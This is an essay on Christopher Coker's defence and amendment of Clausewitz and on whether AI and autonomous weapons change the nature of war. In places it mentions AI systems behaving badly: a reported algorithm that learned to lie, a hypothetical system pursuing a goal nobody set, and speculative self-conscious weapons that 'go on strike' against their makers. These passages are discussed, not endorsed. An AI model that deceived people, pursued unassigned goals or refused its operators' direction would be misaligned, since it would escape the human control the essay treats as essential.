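# Christopher Coker on Clausewitz and whether AI changes the nature of war

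## Clausewitz's account of war and the question AI raises

Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831) was a Prussian general who fought against Napoleon and spent years trying to work out what war is. He died of cholera before finishing his treatise, *On War*, which his widow published in 1832. Military academies around the world still assign it. Now that some weapons pick their own targets and artificial intelligence (AI) advises commanders, readers have a new reason to argue about whether war is still what Clausewitz described.

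Christopher Coker took up that question late in his career. He taught international relations at the London School of Economics until he retired in 2019. According to his LSE profile, he died in September 2023. He defended Clausewitz in *Rebooting Clausewitz* (2017), which contains little about AI. He wrote about machines mostly in shorter pieces. In *Still 'the human thing'?* (2018), he asked whether war is beginning to escape human control. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of War* (2019), he argued that war will remain what the Greek historian Thucydides called "the human thing" until machines gain self-consciousness. In his last essay, *Debating the Future of War* (2023), he insisted that politics alone cannot explain war's appeal.

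### Force, will and politics

Most military writers before Clausewitz wrote manuals on practical matters such as how to site a camp and how much food a soldier needs. Clausewitz wanted to understand war itself, and he starts by picturing two wrestlers. Each uses physical force to try to make the other do his will, and tries to throw him so that he cannot resist any further. For Clausewitz, war is that duel on a larger scale, "an act of force to compel our enemy to do our will". Force is the means, imposing one's will is the object, and disarming the enemy is the aim of the fighting itself.

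In Clausewitz's account, pure logic drives war to an extreme. A side that holds back will lose to one that does not, so each matches the other's violence. Each also has to fear defeat until it has defeated the other. And each measures its effort against the enemy's power of resistance, which Clausewitz treats as the product of the enemy's means and the strength of his will, so a large army counts for little if the will is close to nothing. A general can roughly count the means, but he can only guess at the will from the strength of the motive behind it.

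Real wars usually stop short of the extreme. They grow out of earlier events that both sides could see, they consist of many acts spread over time, and the loser often hopes to reverse the result later. So each side works with probabilities, and the political purpose of the war matters again, because a government uses it to judge how much effort the war is worth. In this sense, Clausewitz calls war "a continuation of political intercourse, carried on with other means". He does not think the political purpose always prevails, because governments have to adapt it to what force can do, and it can change a great deal as a result.

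Clausewitz also explains why policy still controls war after the fighting starts, and his explanation matters for machines. War comes in pulses of violence and lasts long enough for a "superior intelligence" to steer it. If it were a single burst, it would push policy aside, like a mine that can explode only as it was set to.

### Passion, chance and reason

The opening chapter is the only part of the book that Clausewitz considered finished, and he ends it with what readers now call the trinity. In it, war as a whole is a shifting mix of passion, chance and political reason. By passion he means "primordial violence, hatred, and enmity", which he regards as a blind natural force. Chance is the play of luck and probability, within which "the creative spirit is free to roam". War is subject to reason because it is an instrument of policy. He links passion mainly with the people, chance with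 the commander and his army, and political reason with the government.

No formula fixes the proportions. A theory of war has to hang among the three tendencies like an object between three magnets, and anyone who settles their relationship in advance will lose touch with reality. (In their 1976 translation Michael Howard and Peter Paret called the trinity "paradoxical". Military Strategy Magazine points out that the German adjective means something closer to "wondrous", and that the translators later changed their word to "remarkable".)

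Passion, chance and reason are less closely tied to the people, army and government than they appear to be. Alaraby (2020), in *The Whispering Prussian*, calls the three tendencies the primary trinity and the human groups a secondary one, and complains that interpreters in the era of the world wars saw little except the groups. A future army might contain far fewer people, but chance, the tendency Clausewitz associated with armies, would not necessarily diminish as a result.

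Passion is the part of war that a technically minded reader is most tempted to leave out, and some theorists of Clausewitz's time had already tried to. They imagined civilised governments fighting with less and less feeling and more calculation, until they could compare figures for each side's strength instead of fighting at all. Clausewitz called this "a kind of war by algebra" and thought the wars of his own day had proved its advocates wrong. He argued that because war is an act of force, emotion is bound to enter it, and that how much depends on how important the interests are and how long the conflict lasts.

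### Friction, fog and genius

Clausewitz uses the word "friction" for whatever separates real war from war on paper. He writes, "Everything in war is very simple, but the simplest thing is difficult." He asks the reader to picture a traveller who decides late in the day to cover two more stages, four or five hours on a paved road. The next station has no fresh horses, the country turns hilly, the road gets worse, night falls, and in the end he is glad of any bed. A battalion has the same trouble because it consists of individuals, the least important of whom can hold everything up. Rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one, and danger and exhaustion make things worse. The only lubricant Clausewitz can suggest is combat experience.

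The fog of war is a problem of knowledge. Clausewitz estimated that three quarters of the factors on which action in war depends are uncertain. Reports contradict one another, most are false, and fear multiplies the false ones. He adds that new information often makes a commander less sure, because it arrives gradually and is enough to unsettle the existing plan but not to form a new one. This is a reason to doubt that better sensors will remove the uncertainty.

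Clausewitz thinks a commander needs genius, by which he means a combination of intellect and temperament. He considers two qualities indispensable. The first is *coup d'oeil*, French for a glance, which is the quick recognition of a truth that most minds would miss or reach only after long study. The second is determination, the courage to act on that insight while doubts remain. He says determination does not come from intelligence, since very intelligent people are often irresolute, and he thinks the strongest motives for action come from the emotions.

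A machine adviser can more plausibly supply *coup d'oeil* than determination. Hoffman's 2017 article *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?* quotes a prediction by Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, that learning machines would give more and more commanders *coup d'oeil*. Hoffman, a retired US Marine officer, thinks that such systems will augment a commander's intuition and only rarely displace it entirely. Determination consists in mastering doubt and fear, so a program that has neither cannot show it.

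### Nature and character

Whether any of this would change the nature of war depends on what "nature" means. Soldiers and strategists now commonly use war's "nature" to mean what makes something war in any age, and its "character" to mean the form it takes in a given time and place, including its weapons, organisation and customs. Hoffman counts violence, a contest between opposing wills, and a political motive as war's nature. All three have remained as armies moved from muskets to missiles.

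Later commentators sharpened this distinction from ideas they found in Clausewitz. He did think that war changes with its times. Hughes (2019), reviewing Coker's book in *Clausewitz, still the Master of War?*, quotes his line that "every age had its own kind of war". But where modern writers contrast war's nature with its character, Clausewitz wrote of two natures, an "objective nature" and a "subjective nature", the second being the means that people have to fight with. He also begins his second chapter by calling the nature of war "complex and changeable", which would be an odd description if he thought it never changed.

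His best-known image, the chameleon, causes the same difficulty. In Howard and Paret's translation, war is "more than a true chameleon that slightly adapts its characteristics" to the case at hand. Hoffman, following the historian Hew Strachan, notes that the German word behind "characteristics" was *Natur*, and gives another translation in which war "alters its nature somewhat in each particular case". Hoffman also draws on Antulio Echevarria, who reads Clausewitz as holding that war's objective and subjective natures affect each other. On that reading, new weapons can increase or reduce violence or uncertainty in war, though they will probably never remove either.

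There are two standards for what counts as a change in the nature of war. Colin Gray, a strategist whom Hoffman cites for the stricter one, held that nothing essential in the nature of war changes. By that standard, only the disappearance of passion, chance or political purpose would count as a change. By a looser standard, closer to Clausewitz's German, a big enough shift in their proportions would also count. The strict standard is easier to apply but, as Hoffman suspects, very hard to meet. Someone who adopts it has largely decided the question about AI before examining any of the technology.

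### A drone that strikes unaided

In a hypothetical case, a brigade commander launches a drone at dawn with an instruction to find and destroy air-defence vehicles inside a ten-kilometre square until noon. Nobody approves the individual attacks, which makes the drone an autonomous weapon. At twenty to ten it detects a vehicle and destroys it, killing a crew of three. *War and the coming of Artificial Intelligence*, a note from the Italian research institute T.wai, describes a similar real drone, Israel's Harpy, which loiters until a radar system appears and then attacks without human permission.

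The first element of Clausewitz's trinity is passion. Like an artillery shell, the drone has no feelings about the crew, and Clausewitz never required a weapon to have any. He based his definition of war on hostile intention, which every war contains, and allowed that hostile feeling may be faint or absent. The feelings that matter most to the trinity are those of the two populations, among whom three families now have a new reason for hostility.

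Drones may well change how much passion there is in war and who feels it. Hoffman expects that a public whose robots do the fighting will feel less tied to its government's wars, and that governments will find small wars easier to start and long ones easier to sustain. That is a large change in war's character, and by the looser standard perhaps a change in its nature too. By the strict standard, war's nature would change only if passion vanished on both sides, with machines destroying machines and nobody at home minding much. Even then, hostile intention would remain. If the two governments instead settled the dispute by comparing the size of their drone fleets, that would be war by algebra, which involves no force and so is not war by Clausewitz's definition.

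AI seems less likely to remove chance from war. Drones do not tire or panic, which removes some of the friction at the front, but Hoffman expects new friction from mechanical failure, algorithms that degrade, and systems that learn something their owners never intended. The enemy will also add friction on purpose, and may fool drones with plywood decoy vehicles that have heaters inside. Luck and error would remain even if both sides fielded only machines, and a change in their sources is a change in the character of war rather than its nature.

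But Clausewitz put courage and the creative spirit under this heading as well as luck, and he describes war as always "the collision of two living forces". As long as the drone is one side's tool, the living forces are the brigade and its enemy, and the description holds. If a program also replaced the commander and chose the square, the hours and the whole plan of campaign, chance would remain, but the person who had to face it would be gone. The strict standard doesn't clearly settle whether the nature of war would then have changed, because Clausewitz treated chance and the human qualities needed to face it as a single tendency, and machines might separate them.

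Political reason is the hardest test. The strike at twenty to ten served a purpose that people had chosen. A government wanted a province, a general wanted the air defences gone, and a brigade commander drew the square. The drone selected a target but had no say in the purpose. T.wai's note calls even the most sophisticated machines "actors, not agents" for now, because they have no motives or aspirations of their own. Letting software choose the target therefore changes war's character but not its nature, however grave the moral consequences. War's nature would be in question if a machine chose the purpose, or if nobody's purpose governed the fighting.

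The second possibility requires a machine that is fast but not necessarily very clever. Suppose the destroyed vehicle belonged to a neutral country whose automatic defences fire back within seconds, and the first side's systems then return fire. Hoffman quotes a US Marine general, James Cartwright, who predicted decision cycles measured in microseconds. Hoffman asks whether political direction at that speed passes to machines, weakens or disappears. Clausewitz's account is weakest here, because he thought policy could keep control of war because war takes time. An exchange that ended before any government had heard of it would be much like the mine he described.

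Hoffman still concludes that war will remain an instrument of policy as long as people direct it, write the code and field the machines. That seems right for the drone with its square and its noon deadline, but it is much less convincing for the runaway exchange. Somebody wrote the code for that exchange, but perhaps years earlier and with another enemy in mind, so it provides only weak political direction.

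## How Coker defends and amends Clausewitz

Clausewitz relied on politics to limit war, and Coker thought modern governments had largely neglected that part of his theory. He argued this in *Rebooting Clausewitz* (2017), a short book for undergraduates who struggle with *On War*. In it he invented three conversations between Clausewitz and modern audiences and set essays around them. Coker thought Clausewitz specialists talked too much among themselves, but he disagreed with the philosopher W. B. Gallie that Clausewitz needed to be "saved from the Clausewitzians".

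Dale Eikmeier, who teaches at the US Army's staff college, likes the approach. Eikmeier (2017), in *Book Reviews*, writes that soldiers can learn Clausewitz's theory without reading Clausewitz, just as physicists learn Newton's laws without reading Newton. The drawback is that Coker writes both the questions and the answers. Eikmeier finds the imaginary Clausewitz accurately sourced, but the arguments he wins still rest on Coker's reading of *On War*.

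### Three imaginary conversations

Coker imagines Clausewitz at West Point, the US Military Academy, where cadets ask him what a theory of war is for. Clausewitz admits that he wrote his book for senior officers and policymakers, and that cadets have too little experience to appreciate it. Coker puts him there anyway because he wants students to learn the basics early. Clausewitz did not mean a theory to be a recipe like those of earlier writers, whose rules promised victory to anyone who followed them strictly. Hughes points out that the enemy may be following the same rules.

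Roberto Castelar, a political theorist who reviewed the book for an LSE blog, thinks this lesson is useful well beyond the army. He says Clausewitz refused to force rigid systems onto an uncertain world but still held that people need theories to guide their actions. But Castelar finds the subject too abstract for an opening, and would have begun with Napoleon's wars or with the difference between war's essence and its character.

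Clausewitz spends an evening in Washington at the Center for the American Century after Next, a think tank Coker invented, discussing Iraq and Afghanistan with a journalist, a national security scholar and a retired Marine general. For Clausewitz, strategy means using battles to achieve the purpose of the war. An army can therefore win nearly every battle and still have no strategy if nobody has decided what the battles are for. Hughes reports that Coker considers US military culture "a-strategic" and thinks it has largely forgotten how to win efficiently. Coker follows the growth of the Iraqi resistance after the 2003 invasion and concludes that US policy unintentionally created the conditions for Islamic State.

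Antulio Echevarria, whose reading of Clausewitz's two natures Hoffman used, remarked in an endorsement that the book also reveals what Coker thinks of leading American and British institutions. (He is also the author of "Coker on Clausewitz", the opening chapter of Hurst's *Coker on War* (2026), a collection in Coker's memory that the publisher announced for September 2026.)

The third conversation takes place at a Military History Circle in London, and Eikmeier thinks "interrogation" would be a better word for it. The members press Clausewitz on causality, quantum physics, mathematical prediction and technology, and he rebuts some of their criticisms and accepts others. They also ask what history is good for, and Coker finds four uses in Clausewitz: a historical example can illustrate an idea, ground a theory in experience, show that a theory could be true, or prove a theoretical proposition.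 The last is by far the most demanding. One battle is enough to show that a small force can beat a large one, but it would take many battles, each known in detail, to prove that surprise usually works.

Technology is only one of several topics at the London meeting, and none of the book's six chapter titles mentions AI or robots. Some readers may have expected more, because the Portobello Bookshop's description of *Rebooting Clausewitz* mentions a visit to a robotics institute in Santa Fe, where Clausewitz discusses how scientists are reshaping the future of war. Hurst, the publisher, describes the London meeting instead, as do Eikmeier and Hughes. Ex Libris, a Swiss bookseller, prints the Santa Fe description directly above a table of contents that lists London. The description most likely dates from an earlier plan for the book.

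### Politics as a limit on war

Coker reads Clausewitz's line that war is the continuation of politics as more hopeful than the common view that politics ends where war begins and that a war proves politics has failed. If politics continues during a war, politicians may deserve blame for starting it, but they can also stop it from escalating. According to Castelar, Coker thinks hardly anyone has taken this role of politics seriously, even in very recent conflicts.

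Suppose a government goes to war to recover a border town. The town is worth some casualties to the government, but at some point the losses would outweigh its value. Ministers who keep the town in mind have a reason to refuse a general who wants to march on the enemy's capital. If they only want to win, they don't have that reason, and it is hard to say when they should stop.

Politics can also make wars bigger. After the French Revolution, whole peoples "were in the scale on either side", as Clausewitz put it (quoted by Hughes), and governments could ask far more of them. So Coker's claim best fits a government that has a limited aim, can hold its army and public to that aim, and has time to step in. Castelar adds that Clausewitz did not mean democratic politics in the modern sense, and thinks the idea therefore needs reworking.

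### Data and the will to fight

Hughes presents Coker's book as a reply to critics who think new technology has made Clausewitz obsolete. He says Coker works "big data", the collection and analysis of very large amounts of information, into Clausewitz's view of war. But the detailed argument about data is probably Hughes's own, since he gives page numbers when he reports what Coker wrote about Iraq and none when he discusses data.

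Hughes argues that an army needs a theory before it can know what intelligence to collect, and that a mass of data alone is not enough to explain how a society at war is changing. He thinks the Pentagon's planners in 2003 believed they had reinvented and tamed war. He quotes James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, who admitted in 2014 that the United States had underestimated Islamic State and overestimated the Iraqi army. Clapper called the will to fight "an imponderable", and Clausewitz had found it just as hard to measure.

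Clapper's admission is good evidence that the problem persisted after satellites and computers arrived, but it does not show that more data could never help. Analysts who missed the collapse of one army might predict the next from desertion records or soldiers' messages home. Hughes grants that technology has overcome many of the limits on intelligence that Clausewitz described. He also notes that Clausewitz distrusted mainly reports from the field and thought high-level political intelligence essential. But an army's will depends partly on how the fighting goes, so even a very good estimate made before the war may soon be out of date once it starts.

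### If Clausewitz had read Darwin

Coker's main amendment comes in an essay titled "What if Clausewitz had read Darwin?". Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, twenty-eight years after Clausewitz died, and Coker blames many of the gaps in *On War* on the science of its day. He calls Clausewitz's aims both too ambitious and too modest. Eikmeier considers the essay the book's most original contribution and says Coker "sticks his neck out" in it.

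Coker imagines Clausewitz asking four questions that come from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a Dutch biologist who studied animal behaviour and shared a Nobel Prize in 1973. They ask about a behaviour's evolutionary origins, its mechanisms, its development within an individual animal's life and its function. For example, a newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill. The mechanism is that the sight of the spot sets off the pecking. The function is to get food, which the parent regurgitates in response. The behaviour's origins lie in its evolution among the gull's ancestors.

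Coker changes the question about development, which biologists call ontogeny. For the gull, it covers how a chick's aim improves over its first days. Coker uses the word for the evolution of war through history, as van den Dungen (2022) explains in *Book Review*, discussing one of Coker's later books. Some change of this kind was probably unavoidable, because a war doesn't grow up the way a gull does.

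Coker uses the four questions to identify what Clausewitz explains and what he leaves out. In *On War*, Clausewitz writes a great deal about mechanisms, such as the fear and rivalry that drive each side to match the other's violence. He also writes a fair amount about history, since he thought each age had its own kind of war. He writes almost nothing about origins. He begins with two wrestlers who are already fighting and doesn't ask how human beings came to fight wars.

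Clausewitz's claim that war serves policy is about what a government wants from a particular war. It doesn't answer Tinbergen's question about function, which is what a behaviour does that helps it persist. A government can lose a war and get nothing it wanted, and people will still go on fighting wars. Clausewitz can explain why that government fought, but Coker needs something like Darwin to explain why people keep fighting wars after so many failures.

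According to Hughes, Coker also argues that neuroscience and evolutionary psychology, which explains habits of mind by the advantages they gave our ancestors, have vindicated Clausewitz's view of war and even expanded it. Castelar reports that Coker finds support in social psychology and business strategy as well. Evolutionary psychology probably supports Clausewitz most strongly on passion. If human beings evolved to act on anger, fear and loyalty, Clausewitz was right to think that governments could never reduce war to algebra.

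That does support Clausewitz, but only on a fairly general claim. Plenty of writers before him knew that soldiers get angry and frightened. Evolutionary psychology has much less bearing on his more distinctive ideas, such as the claim that war is an instrument of policy. If anything, it makes that claim look incomplete, because people with an inherited readiness to fight may find war attractive whatever their government wants from it.

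Coker returned to the scheme four years later in *Why War?* (2021), which gives each of the four questions its own chapter. Its introduction calls Tinbergen's the most compelling of all explanations for the persistence of war. This is a little odd, because four questions are not yet an explanation. They are useful because they stop a writer from answering one question and assuming he has answered all four.

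Van den Dungen, who works at a peace institute in The Hague, objects that Coker looks only at the individual and ignores the state, the weakness of international institutions and the people who profit from war. He calls the behaviour of seagulls irrelevant. He also notes that Coker treats culture as one of the things that keep war going, through euphemisms such as "the Fallen", but seems reluctant to admit that people can change their culture.

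The complaint about seagulls is misplaced, because Coker borrows Tinbergen's questions rather than his findings about birds, and holds that other animals do not wage war. The complaint about the state is stronger, and it weakens *Why War?* more than *Rebooting Clausewitz*, because Clausewitz had already given the government a central place. Coker's two books make a better case together than *Why War?* does alone.

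### Sun Tzu and Thucydides

In his last chapter, Coker asks who could replace Clausewitz and considers only two candidates, Sun Tzu and Thucydides. Tradition attributes the ancient Chinese treatise *The Art of War* to Sun Tzu. Eikmeier reports that Coker regards it as a list of aphorisms without context. A reader can learn from it that all war is deception, but not when deception fails or what to do when both sides try it. Coker sees Thucydides, who wrote the history of the war between Athens and Sparta, as a historian who raised the great questions about war without answering them.

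This ranking depends on the idea of theory that Coker sets out at West Point. Clausewitz comes first because he defines war and explains how its parts affect one another, which neither of the others set out to do. A reader who wanted to know what war feels like inside a city, or how fear and honour cause one, might well start with Thucydides. Coker would hardly have minded, since Hurst describes the other two as complementing Clausewitz in its summary of *Rebooting Clausewitz*, and Coker himself returned to Thucydides when he wrote about machines.

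### Castelar's objections

Castelar disputes where Coker places Clausewitz in the history of ideas. Coker sees him as a man of the Enlightenment who believed in human autonomy and progress and owed a great deal to Kant. He also sees some Romantic influence, chiefly in Clausewitz's interest in psychology. Castelar replies that Clausewitz cared most about history, experience, uncertainty and the particular case, which don't fit the mainstream Enlightenment very well. Castelar doesn't think the disagreement matters much to Clausewitz's relevance today. The two descriptions may also be largely compatible, since someone can believe in reason and still doubt that it can remove uncertainty in war.

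Castelar's objection about ethics is more serious. He says that most modern readers argue less about why the United States failed in Iraq and Afghanistan than about whether it should have fought there. They also care about the people who suffered. There is little about either concern in *On War*. On suffering, Coker answers that we should not judge people of the past by present standards. Castelar thinks this is sound advice but points out that it gives us no reason to find their ideas relevant.

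Coker has a better answer on the ethics of war in general. He argues that Clausewitz wanted to control war as much as any modern reader does. Clausewitz studied how wars develop and what people can do about it, rather than judging them by timeless principles, and he concluded that politics could stop them from escalating. Castelar recognises this as roughly what we now call realism, and doubts that it will satisfy anyone who believes that moral principles apply to every war.

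Castelar is right that Coker's account doesn't answer the main question for people who judge war by moral principles, which is whether a war is just. A government could invade a neighbour for one province, take it in a week with few deaths and stop where it had planned to. By Coker's account, politics would have kept the war limited, as it should, but the invasion might still be unjust. Even so, Castelar thinks these people can use what Clausewitz says about containing war.

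## Why Coker thinks war stays human until machines are self-conscious

Thucydides defined war only as *to anthropon*, "the human thing". Coker used the phrase in the title of his 2018 article, *Still 'the human thing'?*, which grew out of the 2017 Kenneth Waltz lecture, an annual event at Aberystwyth University. Waltz was an American theorist of international relations. In *Man, the State and War* (1959), he looked for the causes of war in three places, which he called "images": human nature, the state and the system of states.

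Coker thinks Waltz's 1959 picture of human nature is out of date. People then believed that only human beings could play chess, fly a plane or compose music. Computers now beat us at chess and fly planes without us, and biologists have found social intelligence and complex emotions in other animals. So to show that war is human, Coker looks at what people are willing to die for rather than at skills once thought unique to us.

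### Dying for territory

Coker applies the four questions he took from Tinbergen to one feature of war, people's willingness to die defending their territory. On its origins, he sides with Thomas Hobbes, who thought life without government was violent, against Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who blamed property and farming. Early humans could often move on when rivals appeared, and Coker thinks war began when they had nowhere left to flee. He takes from the biologist Edward Wilson the idea that defending territory is worthwhile only when the energy it saves outweighs the likely injury and death from fighting. He then draws on Montesquieu to argue that weak defenders learned to organise their resistance, which also made them able to organise raids.

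Saving energy does not explain why Edward Thomas, an English poet, enlisted in the First World War at thirty-seven. Asked why, he scooped up a handful of soil and said, "literally for this". Coker says that by Thomas's time romanticism and nationalism had turned the defence of land into the defence of an idea. The mechanisms that keep war going include literature, history and religion, and above all the myths people make from them. Mark Twain thought Walter Scott's novels had infected the American South with ideals of chivalry, and Coker suspects he had a point. But Coker also says people can talk themselves out of war by telling different stories, which partly answers van den Dungen's complaint that Coker seems reluctant to admit culture can change.

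Coker traces the history of the behaviour by comparing tribes with nations. A tribe relies largely on kinship, while a nation extends the feeling of family to millions of strangers, so that its citizens will die for people they never meet.

His answer about function, the strangest of the four, is that "the function of war is to serve itself." His example is suicide bombers. Following the sociologist Rodney Stark, he argues that believers value a demanding religion more because of what they give up for it. Each bomber also becomes a role model for others, so war can keep going whether or not it benefits anyone. In *Why War?* he made the different and more doubtful claim that war has been one of the best ways of improving our "future fitness". Swanson (2022), an anti-war writer who reviewed the book with open contempt, calls that line meaningless.

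Coker uses this to show that only humans wage war as we do. Ants also die defending territory, so a willingness to die can't be the whole difference, and the reasons for fighting matter more. Thomas could have asked whether England was worth dying for and stayed at home, which an ant presumably can't do. An automatic gun could hold a hill until the enemy destroyed it, but unlike Thomas it would have no reasons of its own for fighting.

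### Tools and horses

But people have always fought with tools. Coker mainly criticizes Waltz for thinking that our fate depends largely on our relationships with other people, and not on our relationship with technology. He prefers the account of Bruno Latour, a French sociologist who included tools in what he called the social. Latour counts anything that makes an action possible or impossible as part of agency. A hammer qualifies, even though it has no intentions, because a person can't hammer in a nail without one.

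Coker extends the point to animals, following a criticism of Waltz by Erika Cudworth and Stephen Hobden. People first put a rope in a horse's mouth around 3700 BCE. A horse delivers roughly seven times the power of a man and eats plants that people can't. Its instinct is to run from danger, and riders learned to turn that instinct into a charge at the enemy. The partnership lasted much longer than most people think. The German army mobilised 1.8 million horses in the First World War and 2.7 million in the Second, when it had one for every four soldiers. About two-thirds of them died.

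Horses changed how fast armies moved and how much land an empire could hold, but nobody counts the horses in Hitler's invasion of Russia among those who waged it. Coker concludes that horses and machines have both enormously enhanced human agency without becoming agents as we are. This is probably his best historical argument, because a horse has fears of its own and can bolt, which makes it a closer precedent for an autonomous weapon than a rifle is.

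Tools also affect who fights. Coker cites research suggesting that women could match men at hunting with spear-throwers but not with bows, which need more upper-body strength. He thinks the bow helped make war a male activity and that newer technology is letting women back in. Strategists would class all of this as part of war's character.

His example of drone pilots fits his argument less well. Monitoring systems track a pilot's brain rhythms, heart rate and eye movements, and if the pilot seems too stressed, the military can transfer control to someone else. Coker describes this as enhancing our agency by "empowering machines to manage us". The monitoring may well enhance the air force's agency, but it reduces the pilot's. Latour's broad sense of agency makes that difference easy to miss, because it covers whatever the whole network can do, regardless of who is in charge.

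### Competence and the fourth image

Coker then draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between competence and comprehension. Dennett argued that something can do a task very well without understanding it. Coker's example is a smart lift, which plans its own trips to save time and energy and adjusts its speed to reduce passengers' discomfort. The lift has no neurons or sense organs, and it doesn't know what discomfort is.

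The distinction helps Coker explain why war can stay human even though machines have taken over one supposedly human skill after another since 1959 and will probably take over many of a soldier's skills too. If skill were what made war human, each new machine would make it less so. But a drone can find a tank faster than any pilot without knowing that it is in a war, just as the lift doesn't know that anyone is uncomfortable.

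He then asks whether AI could become a "fourth image", a new source of war alongside Waltz's three. If a faulty warning system reported an attack and a frightened president retaliated, the president's fear would have turned the machine's error into a war, and Waltz's first image already covers fear. An arms race in autonomous weapons would fit the third image, because states arm when they cannot trust one another. AI would need its own image only if the explanation for some war lay in the machines themselves.

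Coker seems to assume that a fourth image would require machines with minds of their own, but that isn't obvious. If two countries' automatic defences got into a runaway exchange, neither system would want anything, yet a historian would still have to explain the fighting by how the two systems interacted. A fourth image could therefore appear long before a self-conscious machine does.

### The threshold

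In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of War* (2019), Coker argues that war will remain the human thing until machines gain self-consciousness. He asks whether AI will fundamentally change war's character, but his answer is more about its nature, since weapons and armies could change almost beyond recognition while people were still the ones at war. He separated the two more clearly in *Thinking about the future of war*, a late chapter for the *Routledge handbook of the future of warfare* (2023), edited by Gruszczak and Kaempf. There he concluded that AI will once again change the character of war, but that many years will pass before it changes war's nature.

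The 2018 article suggests why Coker makes self-consciousness the threshold. He accepts there that animals are conscious but denies that horses are agents in the way people are, so consciousness can't be enough for that kind of agency. Self-consciousness means awareness of oneself as a subject, and a being that had it could ask what it was fighting for. T.wai's note, which shares several passages with Coker's article, lists questions that machines do not ask, such as why they are taking risks and whether they are willing to die. It adds that machines have no innate desire to go on existing. A machine without that desire sacrifices nothing when an enemy destroys it.

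Even so, self-consciousness may be the wrong threshold. A self-aware program with copies in four data centres would risk very little by sending one robot into battle. And a system without self-awareness might still fight a long campaign for a goal that nobody gave it. Coker would still have to call that war human, even if no human had wanted it.

Nobody would know for certain when a machine had become self-conscious because, as Coker admits, we don't know what consciousness is. He mentions integrated information theory, which treats consciousness as the way information feels when it is processed in certain complex ways, but he doesn't offer a test. In *The Coming of 'Killer Robots'* (2013), he was willing to bet that robots would share their thoughts with us within thirty years, but by 2018 he thought the day when machines could think for themselves was "a long way off" and reported that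 some scientists think it will never come. He was similarly cautious in a University of Oxford interview, *Will War still need us?* (2019), in which he explained why people were likely to keep control of future wars. AI has become far more capable since then, but that alone would not show that a machine had become self-conscious.

### Dangers that come sooner

Coker worried more about machines that fall well short of self-consciousness. In *The future of war* (2018), a magazine article, he wrote that the real danger may lie in handing key decisions to machines "not nearly as intelligent as ourselves". A weapon with the authority to kill is extremely dangerous even if it isn't clever.

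He took seriously the case for handing over that authority. Soldiers carry out revenge attacks, dehumanise the enemy and sometimes enjoy killing. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who has tried to design a conscience for military robots, calls being human "the weakest point in the kill chain". A robot would not panic or hate anyone. Coker suspected much of this was wishful thinking, because a robot's conscience would be only as good as its program, and he pointed out that the programmer might be Russian.

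T.wai's note adds that a machine is logical rather than rational, as a person is, and would make the same decision repeatedly. A person weighs winning against acting rightly and may decide differently when circumstances change. This was a fair description of a robot that follows fixed rules, but it is less accurate for a system that learns from experience. The worry with such a system would be closer to the opposite, that nobody can predict what it will do.

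A machine might also learn from us. Coker notes that we already want some machines to lie, such as a robot nurse that might tell a dying soldier he will reach the hospital. He also cites a press report that a Facebook algorithm had begun to lie after observing how its users behaved. He was most depressed by the prospect that machines will copy us, conclude that war is what humans do, and help us wage it more effectively than ever. They would not need to be self-conscious to do this, since a machine can imitate a habit without understanding it.

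By 2023 Coker was more concerned with what machines might do to people. He wrote that the danger of computers is "that we begin to think like them", rather than that they will think for us. As a historical example, he described how the machine gun changed Western powers' idea of war in the late nineteenth century. They saw the gun as the embodiment of industrial efficiency, with more output for less input, and thought it would make people without one "see reason". They therefore regarded anyone who kept resisting as unreasonable.

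There is little evidence that computers are doing the same. Some people feared that drone pilots would lose their moral skills and come to see war as a game, but Coker said this hadn't happened. He still expected new technology to make people "machine friendly" by default. If he was right, war could stop being the human thing without any machine becoming self-conscious, because the people fighting it would have changed.

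In *Civilisation and War*, Coker recalls Clausewitz's warning against "war by algebra" and thinks it may now be on the horizon. This worries him because war is "not algorithmic". A few lines later he writes that we may have reached the end of war's first phase, the one Thucydides called the human thing. He doesn't mention self-consciousness there, and the remark is hard to reconcile with his view that war stays human until machines are self-conscious. The two may be compatible if he meant that machines could push human feeling out of much of the fighting while people still decided what it was for. But if that is enough to end war's human phase, self-consciousness is the wrong threshold.

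### Machines on strike

Coker was surprisingly relaxed about what self-conscious machines would do. He cites Steven Pinker, who sees no reason why a superintelligent computer should be a psychopath, since psychopaths are products of human evolution. He then borrows an idea from the physicist Paul Davies about why we have not heard from alien civilisations. Only robots could survive the distances and radiation of space travel. Over thousands of years such robots might have become superintelligent and lost interest in the physical world, and they may now be parked in deep space proving theorems. Coker suggests that our own killer machines might likewise "go on strike" and take us out of the war business. (In 2013 he had opened his article on killer robots with a Chinese factory owner's dream of a worker that never strikes.)

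In that case there would be no fourth image. Coker admits that people would lose a good deal of agency, but thinks they might also escape the security dilemma, in which each side arms because it fears the other, which makes the other more afraid.

This is a guess built on another guess. If self-conscious machines refused to fight, war would end only if armies had forgotten how to fight without them. Otherwise the generals would go back to using people, and war would be as human as it used to be. So even on Coker's account, self-consciousness would only make it possible for machines to become parties to a war, and they might still refuse.

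### What politics leaves out

Coker most fully explains what human beings would give up if they could hand war over entirely to machines in his 2023 essay. He says we cannot understand war's appeal or resilience by looking only at politics. War also has what he calls existential and metaphysical sides.

The existential side of war is the experience of those who fight, including the power they gain from it. Coker thinks this probably drew many of the young men and women who went to Syria to join Islamic State. A political account can explain what the group's leaders wanted from the war, but a recruit from a quiet suburb may have mainly wanted to take part in history. Art and storytelling are also part of this side of war, since they turn suffering into something people admire.

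Coker uses "the metaphysical side" to mean sacrifice, which he defines as the willingness to die, as distinct from the willingness to kill. He thinks sacrifice makes war sacred to both soldiers and civilians, and that neither states nor their enemies could wage war without it. His example is Ukraine. He also reports that anxiety and depression seem to decline when a society is at war, and suggests that many people want to experience the heroic at least once.

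This is compatible with Clausewitz, who made passion part of the trinity and, as Coker points out, more than once called war a mystery. But Coker gives much more weight to the individual's reasons for fighting than Clausewitz does. Clausewitz treats the passion of a people as something a government has to reckon with and can draw on. Coker is interested in what fighting means to the person doing it, which may have little to do with the government's purpose.

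Coker wrote in *Why War?* that nobody could wage war unless people were ready to make sacrifices for one another. Swanson makes the good objection that presidents, arms makers and drone pilots seem to wage it without sacrificing much. This doesn't fit wars like Ukraine's, which need very large numbers of people to risk their lives. It fits a distant power's campaign of drone strikes much better, because one side hardly needs to sacrifice anything. Coker would have to say either that such a campaign is not quite a war or that sacrifice is less essential than he thought.

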